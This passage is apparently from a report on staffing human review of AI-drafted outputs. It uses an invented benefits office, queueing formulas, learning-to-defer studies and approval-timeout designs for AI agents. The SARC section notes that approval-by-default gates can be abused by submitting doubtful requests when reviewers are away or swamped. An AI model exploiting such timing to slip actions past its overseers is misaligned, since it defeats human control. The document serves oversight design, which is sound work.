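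Chow's rule treats all reviewers as equally good at every case. Learning to defer also estimates how likely a person is to get a particular case right. Suppose the drafting system has a 70% chance of getting letter A right and a reviewer has a 72% chance, because the file lacks a fact that neither can guess. For letter B, the chances are 85% and 99%. A low-confidence trigger would send A to the reviewer, but review would raise the chance of a correct letter by only 2 percentage points for A, compared with 14 for B.

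Without workload limits, this method could send every case to the best reviewer. Alves, Leitão and colleagues describe a system with such limits, called DeCCaF, in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024). One model estimates the chance that an automatic decision will be right. Another estimates the chance that each analyst will be right, and can learn from past cases that only one analyst decided. A solver then assigns a whole batch of cases at once to maximize the expected number of correct decisions within each analyst's limit for that period.

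The researchers tested DeCCaF on fraud alerts from synthetic bank account applications, with teams of nine simulated analysts. They ran six scenarios, combining two alert rates with three ratios of false-alarm cost to missed-fraud cost. The analysts handled about nine-tenths of the alerts and the model handled the rest, so the experiment tested who should review which alert, not how many alerts people should review.

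DeCCaF beat an existing learning-to-defer method in five of the six scenarios, and the researchers report an average reduction of 8.4% in errors, weighted by their seriousness. In one scenario, a missed fraud counted as 1 and a false alarm as about 1/18. The weighted total per 100 alerts was 3.4 with DeCCaF, 3.63 with the existing method, 4.0 with random assignment, and 4.58 when the model decided everything. In the sixth scenario, DeCCaF's model of the analysts could not reliably predict whose decisions would be right, and DeCCaF did no better than random assignment.

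FiFAR, the earlier dataset, simulates 50 analysts, with anywhere from none to half of them absent from each batch. Across 300 test scenarios, it compares a simple method with two that model individual analysts. The simple method ranks applications by fraud score, rejects the top 5%, assigns the next highest to analysts at random until they reach their limits, and accepts the rest. With a mixed team, it had the lowest loss, about 755, compared with roughly 780 for the other two and 918 for the fraud model alone.

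Absences had no significant effect when analysts could take up to 20% of cases. When they could take up to 50%, absences raised the loss by about 2% for the method that optimised assignments across the whole batch. That method beat the simple one when the team consisted only of analysts who followed the model's score closely, used few features of the case, or treated older applicants unfairly. So the best method depended on which kind of analysts the researchers simulated.

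Both studies leave out much of what could go wrong in a real team. A formula sets each simulated analyst's chance of error from the details of the case and the model's score, but not from tiredness, time pressure or the number of cases already reviewed. When half the team is absent, the rest stay exactly as accurate as before, which is a strong assumption to make about real people. Alves and colleagues say that simulated experts cannot replace real ones and that a working system would need data from real experts.

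Real analysts would also notice which cases the system sent them. Alves and colleagues warn that the most skilled analysts might get the hardest cases and look worse in performance reviews. They suggest giving everyone some randomly chosen cases to make comparisons fairer.

*Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (Wu, Kher and Smyth, 2026) describes a method for assigning tasks to people or models while learning how accurate each one is. Each task goes to the person or model with the highest estimated accuracy after subtracting a penalty, which grows when they have had more than their agreed share of the work. The penalty approximates a shadow price, the value of a little more of that person's or model's time. In tests with image classifiers, language models and recorded human judgements, the method produced fewer errors than random assignment with the same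 division of work.

The method would be hard to use in the benefits office. It assumes that the correct answer becomes known immediately after each decision, but an office may learn of a mistake months later, on appeal, or never. It also limits each reviewer to a share of the total, so if twice as many letters arrive, each reviewer gets twice as many. DeCCaF caps the number of cases each analyst gets per batch, which is closer to how much a person can do in a working day. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their controlled tests may understate the complexity of real task allocation.

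### Estimating the exception rate before launch

Before launch, an office can only estimate what share of letters its triggers will flag, by running them on past cases or on shadow traffic, where the new system drafts letters that nobody sends. Confidence triggers need drafts from the new system, because old letters have no confidence scores. Neither approach can predict the number of complaints. The office should also run all the triggers together, because some letters may set off more than one. Three triggers that flag 3%, 2% and 2% of letters could together flag anywhere from 3% to 7%, depending on how much they overlap.

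If the triggers flag 300 of 5,000 letters, the estimated rate is 6%, with a 95% margin of about 0.7 percentage points. Reviewers would then get 107 to 133 flagged letters a day, which would take 21 to 27 hours to review. If similar letters come in runs, the range is wider, and with the design effect of 2.8 from the earlier sampling example it would be 98 to 142 letters a day.

This range is for the long-run average, but an office also has to handle its busiest hour. Three reviewers can just keep up with 120 flagged letters if they arrive evenly over an eight-hour day. If 30 of them arrive between nine and ten, that hour's work would take six reviewers, and a backlog starts to form.

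Exceptions often arrive together because they have the same cause. If each letter had an independent 6% chance of being flagged, the office would see between about 100 and 140 flagged letters on 95% of days. Suppose a change in the benefit rules makes 200 of a day's applications unusual enough for a novelty trigger to flag them all. With the usual 6% of the other 1,800, the total is 308 letters, which would take nearly 62 reviewer hours. If this happens on one day in a hundred, the average exception rate rises only from 6% to 6.1%.

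Hendrickx and colleagues list broken sensors and gradual changes in the data among the causes of novel inputs. Either can affect many cases at once, and a power cut can too. One power cut set off a surge of requests for human help from Waymo's driverless taxis. A trial on past cases should therefore include the worst periods on record, such as the week after an earlier rule change.

The estimate also needs repeating after every change of model or policy. *Position* (2026) cites evidence that further training by reinforcement learning can make a model's confidence less accurate. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* found little connection between confidence and correctness, but large and consistent differences in average confidence between models. A cut-off that flagged 6% of letters under the old model might flag 1% under a new one that makes just as many mistakes, and managers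 could easily mistake the shorter queue for an improvement.

### Finding what the triggers miss

If the fault rate among unflagged letters rose from 0.64% to 3%, the office would send out 56 faulty letters a day unread instead of 12, but the queue of flagged letters could look the same. Reviewers who checked a random sample of 40 unflagged letters a day would go from finding about one fault a week to about one a day.

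U.S. Bank's samples from just below the cut-off were a good test of whether to move it, but they could not replace a random sample of everything. FinCEN found that the bank also let non-customers send cash through a money transmitter at its branches. Those transfers never entered the monitoring software, so no sample from below the cut-off could have included them. Employees had referred some of the transfers to compliance staff, but the bank's anti-money-laundering department did not investigate the referrals until June 2013. A later review of six months of transfers through the transmitter found more than $12 million in suspicious transactions. The benefits office should therefore draw its random sample from the list of letters it has posted, not from the trigger software's records.

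## Review time, queues and staffing

If each letter takes 12 minutes to review, the invented office has 32 hours of review a day, or four full shifts, including the random sample. The 12 minutes is an assumption until somebody times real reviews. Even if that figure is right, four reviewers would fall behind, because letters don't arrive just as a reviewer becomes free.

### Timing a review

The office can measure review time with a pilot in which reviewers check letters at the required depth, with no queue building up behind them. Before the pilot, it has to write down what a full review includes, such as opening the applicant's file and recalculating the award. The letters should be chosen at random from a period long enough to include awkward cases. The recorded time should include writing notes, asking colleagues questions, making corrections, and rechecking the corrected letter.

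Time spent working and time spent waiting need separate records. Delasay, Ingolfsson and colleagues (2018), in *Load Effect on Service Times*, a review of how workload affects the time a job takes, write that time as

T = W/S + D

where W is the amount of work in the case, S is the speed of the person doing it, and D is the time when the case is open but nobody is working on it. Suppose a reviewer works on a letter for 10 minutes and waits an hour for a caseworker to answer a question. The applicant's letter is delayed by 70 minutes, but it uses only 10 minutes of review capacity if the reviewer can check other letters in the meantime.

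The pilot should report the spread of review times as well as the average, especially how long the slowest letters take. A pilot can easily miss slow letters. If one letter in 100 needs four hours because it raises a legal question, such letters add 2.4 minutes to the average, but a pilot of 100 letters has a 37% chance of including none.

The pilot is needed even if the review software records times, because reviewers may have rushed to fit the hours available. On the day when the office had only 16 reviewer hours, it cut each review to 8 minutes, and the log would show that a review takes 8 minutes. A manager who multiplied that by 120 letters would wrongly conclude that 16 hours was exactly enough.

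People in many jobs work differently when they are busy. *Doctors Under Load* (Batt and Terwiesch, 2012) found that staff in a crowded hospital emergency department changed their clinical behaviour to speed up treatment, while tasks such as collecting laboratory specimens slowed down. *Modeling Load and Overwork Effects in Queueing Systems with Adaptive Service Rates* (Delasay, Ingolfsson and Kolfal, 2016) cites studies in which toll collectors, loan processors and hospital porters worked faster under load. Some of the cited studies also found that people slowed down when the load stayed high for a long time.

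Logs from an overloaded team can therefore overstate or understate the time a task needs. For review, they probably tend to understate it, because the easiest way to clear a queue is to check less.

### Utilisation and the Erlang C formula

Utilisation is the review time that arriving work demands, divided by the review time available. To calculate it, the office needs the number of letters that reach reviewers per hour, λ. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) obtains this by multiplying the rate of incoming cases by the share the system refers to people. For the flagged letters that gives 250 × 6% = 15 an hour. If each reviewer can clear μ letters an hour and N reviewers are on duty, utilisation is

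ρ = λ / (N × μ)

With μ at 5 an hour, ρ is 60% for five reviewers, 75% for four and 100% for three.

Three reviewers just satisfy Naito's capacity condition, V × L ≤ C, but their queue has no steady state. When few letters arrive, a reviewer sits idle, and the team never has spare time later to make up the lost work. If the queue starts empty and arrivals and review times vary randomly, an average of roughly 10 letters will be waiting after the first day and 25 after a week, and the average keeps growing after that.

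For utilisation below 100%, the Erlang C formula gives the chance that a letter has to wait. A. K. Erlang developed it in the 1910s for telephone systems, and Xiao (2026), in *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation*, uses it for doctors who confirm AI advice. Let a = λ/μ, the average number of reviewers the work keeps busy. Then

P(wait) = B / (A + B)

where A = 1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^(N−1)/(N−1)! and B = a^N / (N! × (1 − ρ)). The mean wait before a review starts, averaged over all letters including those that don't wait, is

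W = P(wait) / (N × μ − λ)

For the flagged letters, a is 3. With four reviewers, A is 13 and B is 13.5, so 51% of letters wait. The mean wait is 0.51/(20 − 15) hours, or 6.1 minutes. A fifth reviewer cuts the mean wait to 1.4 minutes.

The formula assumes that letters arrive independently at a steady average rate (a Poisson process) and that review times follow an exponential distribution, in which most are short and a few are long. It also assumes that reviewers are equally fast, share one queue, take letters in order of arrival and have no other work.

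If the exception rate rises from 6% to 9%, the number of flagged letters goes up by half, but the mean wait with five reviewers goes from 1.4 minutes to about 18 because utilisation rises from 60% to 90%. The random sample has a smaller effect. It adds 5 letters an hour to the original 15, which raises utilisation to 80% and the mean wait to 6.6 minutes.

| Reviewers on duty | 6% flagged | 6% flagged, plus sample | 9% flagged | 9% flagged, plus sample |
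|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | No steady state | No steady state | No steady state | No steady state |
| 4 | 6.1 min | No steady state | No steady state | No steady state |
| 5 | 1.4 min | 6.6 min | 18 min | No steady state |
| 6 | 0.4 min | 1.7 min | 3.4 min | 19 min |
| 7 | 0.1 min | 0.5 min | 1.0 min | 3.7 min |

An 18-minute wait is harmless for a benefits letter that leaves with the evening post, but it might be far too long for a blocked card payment or an AI agent that has paused halfway through a task. In those cases the average wait isn't informative enough, and the office should look at the share of outputs that wait longer than some time t, which is P(wait) × e^(−(Nμ − λ)t). With only the original flagged letters, about one in seven would wait more than 15 minutes if there were four reviewers, and about one in 50 if there were five.

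High utilisation is risky even for letters that can wait, because a small error in the estimated review time can change the wait greatly. Suppose review times have an estimated mean of 12 minutes and a standard deviation of 12 minutes, as in an exponential distribution. A pilot of 100 reviews would then measure the mean to within about 2.4 minutes. With four reviewers, the wait is 6 minutes if the true mean is 12 minutes, 28 minutes if it is 14.4, and under 2 minutes if it is 9.6. A pilot of 400 reviews would halve the margin of error.

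### Uneven review times

The Pollaczek–Khinchine formula drops the assumption about the shape of review times, but it covers only a single reviewer:

W = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + v)/2 × m

Here m is the mean review time, and v is the variance of the review times divided by m². This ratio, the squared coefficient of variation, measures how uneven the times are. The formula still assumes Poisson arrivals.

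Suppose one reviewer gets 30 letters a day and is busy 75% of the time. If every letter takes exactly 12 minutes, v is 0 and the mean wait is 18 minutes. If nine letters in ten take 8 minutes and the tenth takes 48, the average review time is still 12 minutes, but v is 1 and the mean wait doubles to 36 minutes, because letters that arrive behind a slow one have to wait for it.

The same calculation shows why reviewers should share a queue. If four reviewers split the 120 letters into separate queues of 30, the mean wait would be 36 minutes. Sharing one queue would cut the mean wait to 6.1 minutes at the same utilisation, because a slow letter would hold up only one of the four reviewers.

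For several reviewers, a common approximation multiplies the Erlang C wait by (1 + v)/2. The exponential distribution has a v of 1, so it leaves the wait unchanged. Real work can be much more uneven. *Diffusion approximation for efficiency-driven queues* (2015) reports monthly values of v between 1.54 and 5.83 for a call centre. Over that range, the mean wait for one of the office's four reviewers would range from 8 to 21 minutes.

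### Faster drafts and longer queues

In *Queue & AI*, Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) also start from uneven times. They use the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula to compare a team that works by hand with one that reviews AI drafts. The paper is purely theoretical. Its examples use illustrative numbers, and nobody has yet tested the model on workplace data.

The model treats the team as a single server. With AI, a task takes the time to review the draft, r, plus the time to repair any error that gets past the reviewer. If p(r) is the chance of such an error after a review of length r, and R is the average repair time, the mean is

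m_AI = r + p(r) × R

In the paper's main example, a task takes an hour by hand, with little variation (v = 0.1). With AI, every draft needs half an hour of review, and 15% of tasks need further repairs that average 2 hours 20 minutes. The mean time per task falls to 51 minutes, but the variation rises to v = 1.25.

At 0.6 tasks an hour, these figures give a mean wait of 50 minutes by hand and 60 with AI. The team has plenty of spare time, so saving a few minutes per task does little for the queue, while the long repairs block it. At 0.9 tasks an hour, the wait is about 5 hours by hand and 3 hours with AI, because the team working by hand is now close to overload. The two are equal at about 0.76 tasks an hour. In general, AI shortens the wait only if

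(1 + v_AI)/(1 + v_hand) < (m_hand/m_AI)² × (1 − ρ_AI)/(1 − ρ_hand)

The left side is the increase in unevenness, and the right side is how much of an increase the time saving can offset.

Treating a team as one server probably exaggerates the problem. When one of five reviewers is busy with a long repair, the other four can keep working. The model also adds the repair to the original task's time, whereas a real complaint would usually arrive later as a separate job. But the warning about average times is sound, and checking it requires time stamps for every review and a link from each output to any later work it caused.

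#### Why a busy reviewer checks less

Bartolucci and Vivo also let reviewers decide how long to spend on each draft. They assume the same kind of detection curve as Lijo. In the notation of the earlier sections, a reviewer who spends t minutes on a draft bears a total expected cost of

θ × t + p × H × e^(−t/κ)

where θ is the cost of a minute of the reviewer's time and κ is again the average time it takes to find a fault. The cost is lowest if the reviewer skips every draft with p below θκ/H and spends κ × ln(pH/(θκ)) minutes on the others.

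For the office, κ is about 7.5 minutes and H is 300 minutes. If a minute of review on a quiet day uses up only that minute, θ is 1, and the reviewer should check any letter with more than a 2.5% chance of a fault. This is lower than the 5% threshold for a fixed 12-minute review because the reviewer can spend only a minute or two on a low-risk letter. A typical flagged letter, with a 23% chance of a fault, should get about 17 minutes, and the reviewer would then find 89% of the faults in such letters.

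On a busy day, each minute of review also delays every letter in the queue. If that raises θ to 3, the threshold rises to 7.5%, the flagged letter gets 8.5 minutes, and the detection rate falls to 68%, even though the reviewer is neither tired nor careless.

This becomes dangerous when busy periods also bring riskier work. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, the risk threshold for checking a draft rises from 11% to 33% when risky drafts become more common, even though the team is only 62% utilised. That result depends heavily on the penalty they assign to waiting. If letters can safely wait until the evening, the threshold should hardly rise with the queue, and the right response is to let them wait. An office could help by telling reviewers how much delay is acceptable, so they don't sacrifice accuracy for unnecessary speed.

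Wang and Rachev (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Operating Imperfect AI*. In their model, the system should refer fewer cases as the backlog grows and, under certain conditions, more when the AI becomes less reliable.

Incentives can shorten reviews as well. In Xiao's model, a doctor either confirms the AI's advice in 5 minutes, with an assumed accuracy of 90%, or makes an independent diagnosis in 10 minutes, with an accuracy of 95%. Doctors choose the slower method only if they bear more than 60% of the cost of an error. The platform serves its own interests best by making them bear 40% and employing five doctors for 50 patients an hour, whereas independent diagnosis would require at least nine. These figures are also assumed, but they show how an employer that wants fewer reviewers can end up with quicker reviews without asking for them.

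#### When AI relieves an overloaded team

If a team gets more work than it can do by hand, AI helps only if it reduces the total human time per task, including review and repairs, and is used for enough of the tasks. In Bartolucci and Vivo's example, each task takes an hour by hand and 0.85 hours of human time with AI. If 1.1 tasks arrive per hour, the team would need to use AI for at least 61% of them to bring utilisation below 100%. At 1.2 tasks an hour, the team would be overloaded even if it used AI for everything, because 1.2 × 0.85 is 1.02 hours of work per hour.

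Bartolucci and Vivo warn that AI will look better than it is if customers or other departments have to make the repairs and nobody counts them. In the invented office, about 18 faulty letters a day go out when there is no sample. If a third of those led to appeals that took two hours each, the appeals would add 12 hours of work a day, half as much as reviewing all the flagged letters. If the same five reviewers handled the appeals along with the flagged letters and the sample, they would have about 44 hours of work a day and 40 hours to do it in. If a pilot timed only the first review, their workload would appear to be 80% of capacity.

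### Bursts, fatigue and other duties

Most of the assumptions behind these formulas don't hold in real queues. To allow for bursts, Bartolucci and Vivo cite the Kingman approximation, which replaces the 1 in (1 + v)/2 with a measure of how irregular the arrivals are, equal to 1 for Poisson arrivals. If it were 4, and review times had a v of 1, the mean wait in a single reviewer's queue would be 2.5 times as long as with Poisson arrivals.

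The delay caused by a rush at a known time is easier to work out directly. If 30 of the 120 flagged letters arrive between nine and ten, four reviewers will have about 10 left at ten o'clock, and the last of these will wait half an hour. They won't clear the backlog until nearly half past eleven, even if the other letters arrive evenly. Call centres handle such patterns by setting staff numbers separately for each part of the day, as *Forecasting time series of inhomogeneous Poisson processes* (2008) describes for an American bank. The benefits office has an easier remedy because it can choose when its AI system drafts letters.

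Scheduling helps less when the extra work lasts all day. On the day when a rule change causes 308 exceptions, five reviewers who also had to read the sample would finish with 148 letters left over. They can normally clear 40 more letters a day than arrive, so catching up would take nearly four more days.

*Performance Evaluation of Small Call Centres in a Transient Regime* (2024) points out that when arrivals and staff numbers change during the day, the state of the queue at the start also matters. Long-run averages can then overstate or understate the wait. At 90% utilisation, a queue that starts the day empty will take longer than a working day to reach its average wait of 18 minutes. After a rule change, the wait will be far longer than that average for days.

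A long spell of poor AI performance does the same on a larger scale. Wang and Rachev show that a team can keep up in the long run if it can handle the average amount of work that must go to a person, counting both good and bad periods. If the average exceeds the team's capacity, either the queue grows forever or the system releases outputs that break the organisation's own safety limit. Even a team with enough capacity for the average can build up a long queue in a bad period. Suppose 15 letters an hour need review in normal weeks and 30 in one week out of three. Five reviewers can clear 25 an hour, more than the average of 20, but by the end of a bad week about 200 letters will be waiting, a full day's work for the team.

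Fatigue slows reviewers just when the queue is long. If five reviewers handling the flagged letters and the sample slow down by 10%, from 12 minutes a letter to 13.2, the mean wait for a letter rises from 6.6 minutes to about 16. Delasay, Ingolfsson and Kolfal found in simulations that ignoring such changes in speed can make staffing plans swing back and forth. For example, a manager adds people because tired staff are slow, the team recovers and speeds up, and the next calculation gives a lower staffing number. The formulas also leave out any effect of fatigue on accuracy, which has to be measured in experiments.

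Reviewers can protect urgent work by taking flagged letters before sampled ones. If the five reviewers always do this, but finish whatever they have started, flagged letters wait 3.3 minutes on average and sampled letters about 17. Leaving the sampled letters for spare time is sensible because they have already gone out. But if the exception rate rose to 9%, the 180 flagged letters would leave time for only 20 of the 40 sampled ones, and the office would lose half its evidence about what the triggers miss just as the triggers' behaviour changed. The office should therefore set aside the 8 hours for the sample every day. Any shortage of reviewer time will then appear as a growing queue of flagged letters, which managers are more likely to notice.

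Other duties reduce the number of letters reviewers can check. If five reviewers spend a quarter of the day on phone calls and meetings, they can review 18.75 letters an hour, which is enough for the flagged letters but not for the sample as well. If they look at the queue only once an hour, an urgent letter will wait half an hour on average before anyone sees it, however low their utilisation.

Long waits can also create new work. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) studied SNAP call centres, where callers often ring again after giving up. Standard formulas that account for people hanging up don't account for them calling back, so they underestimate the staff needed. Something similar could happen in the benefits office if applicants phone about late letters and the reviewers have to answer.

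### How many reviewers to have on duty

A rule of thumb from queueing theory is to have enough reviewers for the average work, a, plus a margin that grows with its square root:

N ≈ a + β√a

*Staffing Large Service Systems Under Arrival-rate Uncertainty* (2013) calls this square-root safety staffing. A larger β gives shorter waits. With the flagged letters and the sample, a is 4, so a β of 1 gives six reviewers, who would be idle a third of the time. An office with ten times as many letters would need 47 reviewers, who would be idle 15% of the time. Small teams need proportionally more spare capacity, so small offices have a good reason to share reviewers if their work is similar enough.

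The margin covers random variation around a known average, but the average is uncertain before launch. The wider range from the earlier trial was 98 to 142 flagged letters a day. At 142 letters plus the sample, the mean wait would be about 21 minutes with five reviewers and under 4 minutes with six. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, therefore treats the choice of triggers and the number of reviewers as a single decision.

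The office could reasonably start with five reviewers for letters that can wait until the evening, if it can bring in a sixth at short notice. It should start with six for outputs where a delay of minutes matters. Either way, it needs to decide in advance what to do when the work exceeds the plan. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer and tracking the age of the queue, the approvals per hour and the time spent on each approval. When the load exceeds the maximum, the organisation should slow the system down, pause less important agents or add reviewers. In the benefits office, slowing down could mean drafting fewer letters that day.

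All these figures are for people reviewing at a given moment. A reviewer who spends an hour and a half of an eight-hour day on breaks and in meetings has six and a half hours left for reviewing. To keep six people reviewing all day, the office needs eight at work, plus cover for holidays and sickness.

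## What happens when no reviewer is available

The invented office needs eight people at work to keep six of them reviewing, and some days it won't have eight. Its options depend on why people are absent. It knows about holidays and training weeks ahead, so it can arrange cover or draft fewer letters, but it learns about sickness only on the day. If only one person handles a certain kind of letter, the gap may go unnoticed until an applicant complains.

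An overloaded reviewer is harder to spot than an absent one. The roster shows someone on duty, but a letter at the back of a three-hour queue effectively has no reviewer. The review tool can also fail and stop delivering letters. Reviewers may mistake this for a quiet day, so the office should send a dummy letter through the tool every hour and raise an alarm if it doesn't arrive. Some events, such as a flu outbreak or a rail strike, keep most of the team away at once.

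### Cover for ordinary absences

Suppose each reviewer is present on 75% of working days, allowing for holidays, sickness and training, and that one person's absence makes no difference to another's. With n people on the roster, the chance that exactly k of them are present is

n! / (k! × (n − k)!) × 0.75^k × 0.25^(n−k)

The flagged letters need 24 hours of review a day. Each person can review for six and a half hours, so three people supply 19.5 hours, which is too few, and four supply 26. With seven people on the roster, three or fewer are present on about 7% of days, or 18 days in a 250-day working year. With eight on the roster, this happens on about 3% of days.

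Having eight people at work on 95% of days is much more expensive, because the office would have to employ 14. Most offices would probably accept being short on some days, and they need a plan for those days.

Scheduling leave can help as much as hiring. Suppose the team of seven take leave in turns, so that exactly one is always on leave, and the other six are each present 87.5% of the time. Average attendance doesn't change, but three or fewer are present on only about 3% of days, which is as good as having an eighth person.

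A service that needs a reviewer at all hours has to cover 168 hours a week. Someone who works a 40-hour week and is available for 75% of it covers 30 hours, so keeping one reviewer on duty takes 5.6 people. If shifts last eight hours and overlap by 15 minutes for a handover, it takes 5.8.

Requiring more than one approval makes gaps in coverage more common. Microsoft's *Approval Workflows*, a tutorial for software that controls AI agents, describes an option in which M of N reviewers must agree before an action proceeds. If three reviewers are each available 90% of the time, at least one is available 99.9% of the time, but at least two are available only 97.2%.

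### Absences with a shared cause

The arithmetic so far holds only if absences are independent. Two reviewers who are each absent 10% of the time would both be away 1% of the time, or two or three working days a year. If half of each reviewer's time away has a cause that keeps both away, they are both absent about 5% of the time, or 13 working days a year.

Adding reviewers does little to reduce shared absences. A third reviewer with the same pattern would cut the independent gap to 0.1% but leave the shared gap at 5%. The office would do better to pick a deputy who works in another building, or whose login doesn't depend on the same computer system. It may also cause some shared absences itself, for example by sending the whole team on a training day.

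### How long an output can wait

An output's reply limit is the longest it can wait for a reviewer before the delay does harm or an action can no longer be undone. Most of the office's letters can wait until the evening post, but a reply to a customer standing at a till with a blocked card can wait perhaps a minute.

The limit can be shorter than the time a person needs to respond. *Comprehensive assessment of cryogenic storage risk and quality management concerns*, a guide for fertility laboratories, describes what happens when a tank of frozen embryos fails at night. The alarm calls the person on duty, who ideally arrives within 15 to 60 minutes, depending on how far away they live. If the journey takes an hour, the samples may already be damaged, even though everybody followed the procedure.

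The office also has to decide when the clock for a review starts and stops. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inspects how nuclear plants call in emergency staff, and in *Emergency Response Organization Staffing and Augmentation System* (2026) it tells inspectors to find out when each plant's clock starts and stops. Unless the NRC has approved something else, the clock runs from the declaration of an emergency until the responder is ready to start work, so answering the phone doesn't stop it. For AI output, the equivalent clock runs from when the output is ready until the reviewer has made a decision.

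Software documentation is a poor guide to how long a request should wait for a reviewer, because the time limits in it are only examples. Microsoft's tutorial sets a limit of 5 minutes for an agent's request to transfer money, while *Human in the loop*, from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, shows an expense claim that waits up to 7 days. An office that copied the 5-minute limit could refuse letters that could have waited all day.

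### What the system does when the limit passes

If no reviewer replies, a system can by default refuse the action, hold it, move to a safe state, or proceed and have the action reviewed later. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for controlling AI agents in companies, lets each organisation choose whether a request that times out ends or stays on hold.

Under a plain hold, the action waits until someone answers. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), the agent also stops until then. AWS guidance, *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, lists approval steps with no timeout or escalation path as a common mistake because the agent can stall indefinitely. In *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), the system saves the waiting action and the agent continues with other tasks. This avoids idle time, but the agent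 may create more requests for the same absent reviewer.

The usual recommendation is to refuse the action awaiting review. AWS advises a safe fallback, "typically blocking the operation". Microsoft's tutorial also refuses by default. Developers can choose approval instead, but Microsoft calls this rare, reasoning that an unimportant action wouldn't have needed a reviewer.

But refusing can do harm too. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* suggests human approval for some actions, including permanently blocking a bank account. Suppose an AI system notices at 3 a.m. that someone seems to be emptying a customer's account, and asks permission to block it. If nobody replies and the system doesn't block the account, a thief may take the rest of the money. If it blocks the account anyway, a false alarm could lock an innocent customer out permanently. A safe state would be a freeze on outgoing transfers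 until a person can decide in the morning.

Stopping halfway can also be worse than finishing or never starting. An agent that stops while moving customer records may leave some in the old system and some in the new one. It might need to finish or undo the current batch before it can stop safely.

For a flagged letter in the invented office, the choice between holding it and sending it unread depends on how much harm the delay does. If a faulty letter does 300 minutes' worth of harm, a late review still prevents 56 minutes of harm on average (28/120 × 0.8 × 300) and takes 12 minutes. Holding the letter is therefore better as long as the delay costs less than the equivalent of 44 minutes. That is probably true of one day's delay for most letters, but not of a fortnight's delay for someone who can't pay the rent. The office could set defaults like these:

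| Action | Default on no reply | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Award a benefit | Hold for a day, then make a provisional payment | A short delay is tolerable, but a long one leaves the applicant without income |
| Stop a benefit | Hold and keep paying | The office can recover an overpayment more easily than an applicant can recover from an eviction |
| Demand repayment | Hold until a reviewer is free | Waiting costs the office little |
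| Make a £50 emergency payment | Pay and review the next day | The most the office can lose is £50 |
| Change the bank account that receives a payment | Refuse and ask the applicant to confirm | A fraudster may have made the request |

### The SARC scheme

*SARC* works through one such rule. A company's AI agent creates purchase orders, and any order of €50,000 or more goes to the purchasing managers before it takes effect. They have 600 seconds to approve, deny or change it. If they change it, the system checks the new version against its rules. If they don't reply, the system refuses the order. The company chooses the amount and the time limit with its lawyers and the managers responsible for the business.

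*SARC* requires refusal whenever nobody can respond within the time limit. It argues that if approval were the default, the rule would still exist on paper but would have no effect whenever reviewers were too busy. Approval by default would also be easy to abuse, because anyone who wanted a doubtful order to go through could submit it while the managers were away or keep them busy with other requests.

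Refusing an action when no reviewer is available makes sense for purchase orders, because the agent can resubmit a refused order the next day, whereas money already paid may be hard to recover. But this is too simple as a rule for every action, as the bank account example shows. Designers could avoid the problem by treating the temporary freeze as a separate action that needs no approval.

Ten minutes can also be too short. *SARC* includes a simulation with two operators who take an average of 6 minutes per request and are busy 42% of the time. By the Erlang C formula, a request waits only about 1.3 minutes on average for an operator. *SARC* compares this wait with the limit, but the operator also has to reach a decision within the limit. With the exponential review times the paper assumes, about a quarter of requests would have no decision after ten minutes. Nearly a fifth would time out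 even if an operator picked them up immediately.

The simulation covered 50 runs of 1,000 orders each. With the scheme in place, no order above the limit went through without approval, compared with about 27 per run when the company only audited orders afterwards. Every run had two operators throughout, so the simulation did not test what happens when one is absent.

### Deputies and people on call

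A deputy needs the same training, access and authority as the reviewer, as well as regular practice. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends naming the person or role that owns each decision and setting up the escalation route as part of deployment. It also warns, "A name in an escalation table does not preserve operational skill." In the benefits office, a deputy who spent one day a fortnight reviewing would see about 32 flagged letters, seven or eight of them faulty. The office could add letters with known errors to measure what share the deputy catches.

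Some systems pass unanswered requests up the hierarchy instead. The documentation of a small software project, also titled *Human in the loop*, gives an example in which a request goes to the team lead after 5 minutes, the manager after 10 and a vice-president after 15. A vice-president has the authority but may never have reviewed a case. The steps also have to fit within the reply limit. Under the ten-minute limit in *SARC*, the system would have refused the order before the request reached the vice-president. Passing the request to another trained reviewer is usually better.

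A reviewer who is about to go on holiday may want to approve some operations in advance. AWS describes standing approvals, where a reviewer approves a type of operation once and later matching operations go ahead without another approval. It recommends making each approval revocable and limiting it to a specific command or resource. It advises against approving every future operation of a given type, because that removes human oversight from all of them.

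Outside office hours, a rota is only useful if the people on it can be reached. *Ciltius, Altius, Fortius! Our Olympic games* (Lamamri, David and colleagues, 2025) describes how a Paris-region hospital department with 44 doctors tested its alerts before the 2024 Olympics. More than 80% replied during the day, but only 3% replied at night, because their phones were on silent. The hospital's alert systems couldn't override silent mode, so one proposed remedy was to call each person repeatedly. The department was trying to recall its staff in general. People on a formal rota would probably respond better, but an office should test this.

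*When disaster strikes*, a survey of head doctors at Norwegian emergency primary care centres, also suggests that many call-in systems are weak. Only 28% of the doctors thought their system worked well. During a mass-casualty incident in El Paso, however, 132 extra staff came to 16 hospital departments, according to *Report on the El Paso Mass Casualty Incident Hospital Response*. Thirteen departments used at least two ways of contacting people, and half reported that staff also came without being called. People who came uncalled would be of little use for reviewing AI output unless they already had the training and a working login.

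### The order of fallback measures

The office should agree beforehand what to try first. In the order below, it brings in trained people first, then cuts work, and only then accepts weaker review. The thresholds are for the invented office, where five people at work have just enough time to review the flagged letters and the random sample.

| Measure | What starts it | Who decides | What must exist beforehand |
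|---|---|---|---|
| Deputy | Fewer than five reviewers at work, or a gap in a specialist's cover | Shift lead | Regular practice, file access, authority to stop letters |
| On-call rota | No deputy is free, or an urgent output arrives after hours | The system calls automatically | Trained people on paid standby, two contact methods, remote access |
| Second site | Too few people after the calls, or the first site loses its review tool | The shift leads at both sites | Shared rules, training on each other's cases, a separate login system |
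| Postpone sampled work | Less than 32 reviewer hours for the day | Shift lead, for no more than two days | A complete list of posted letters, to sample later |
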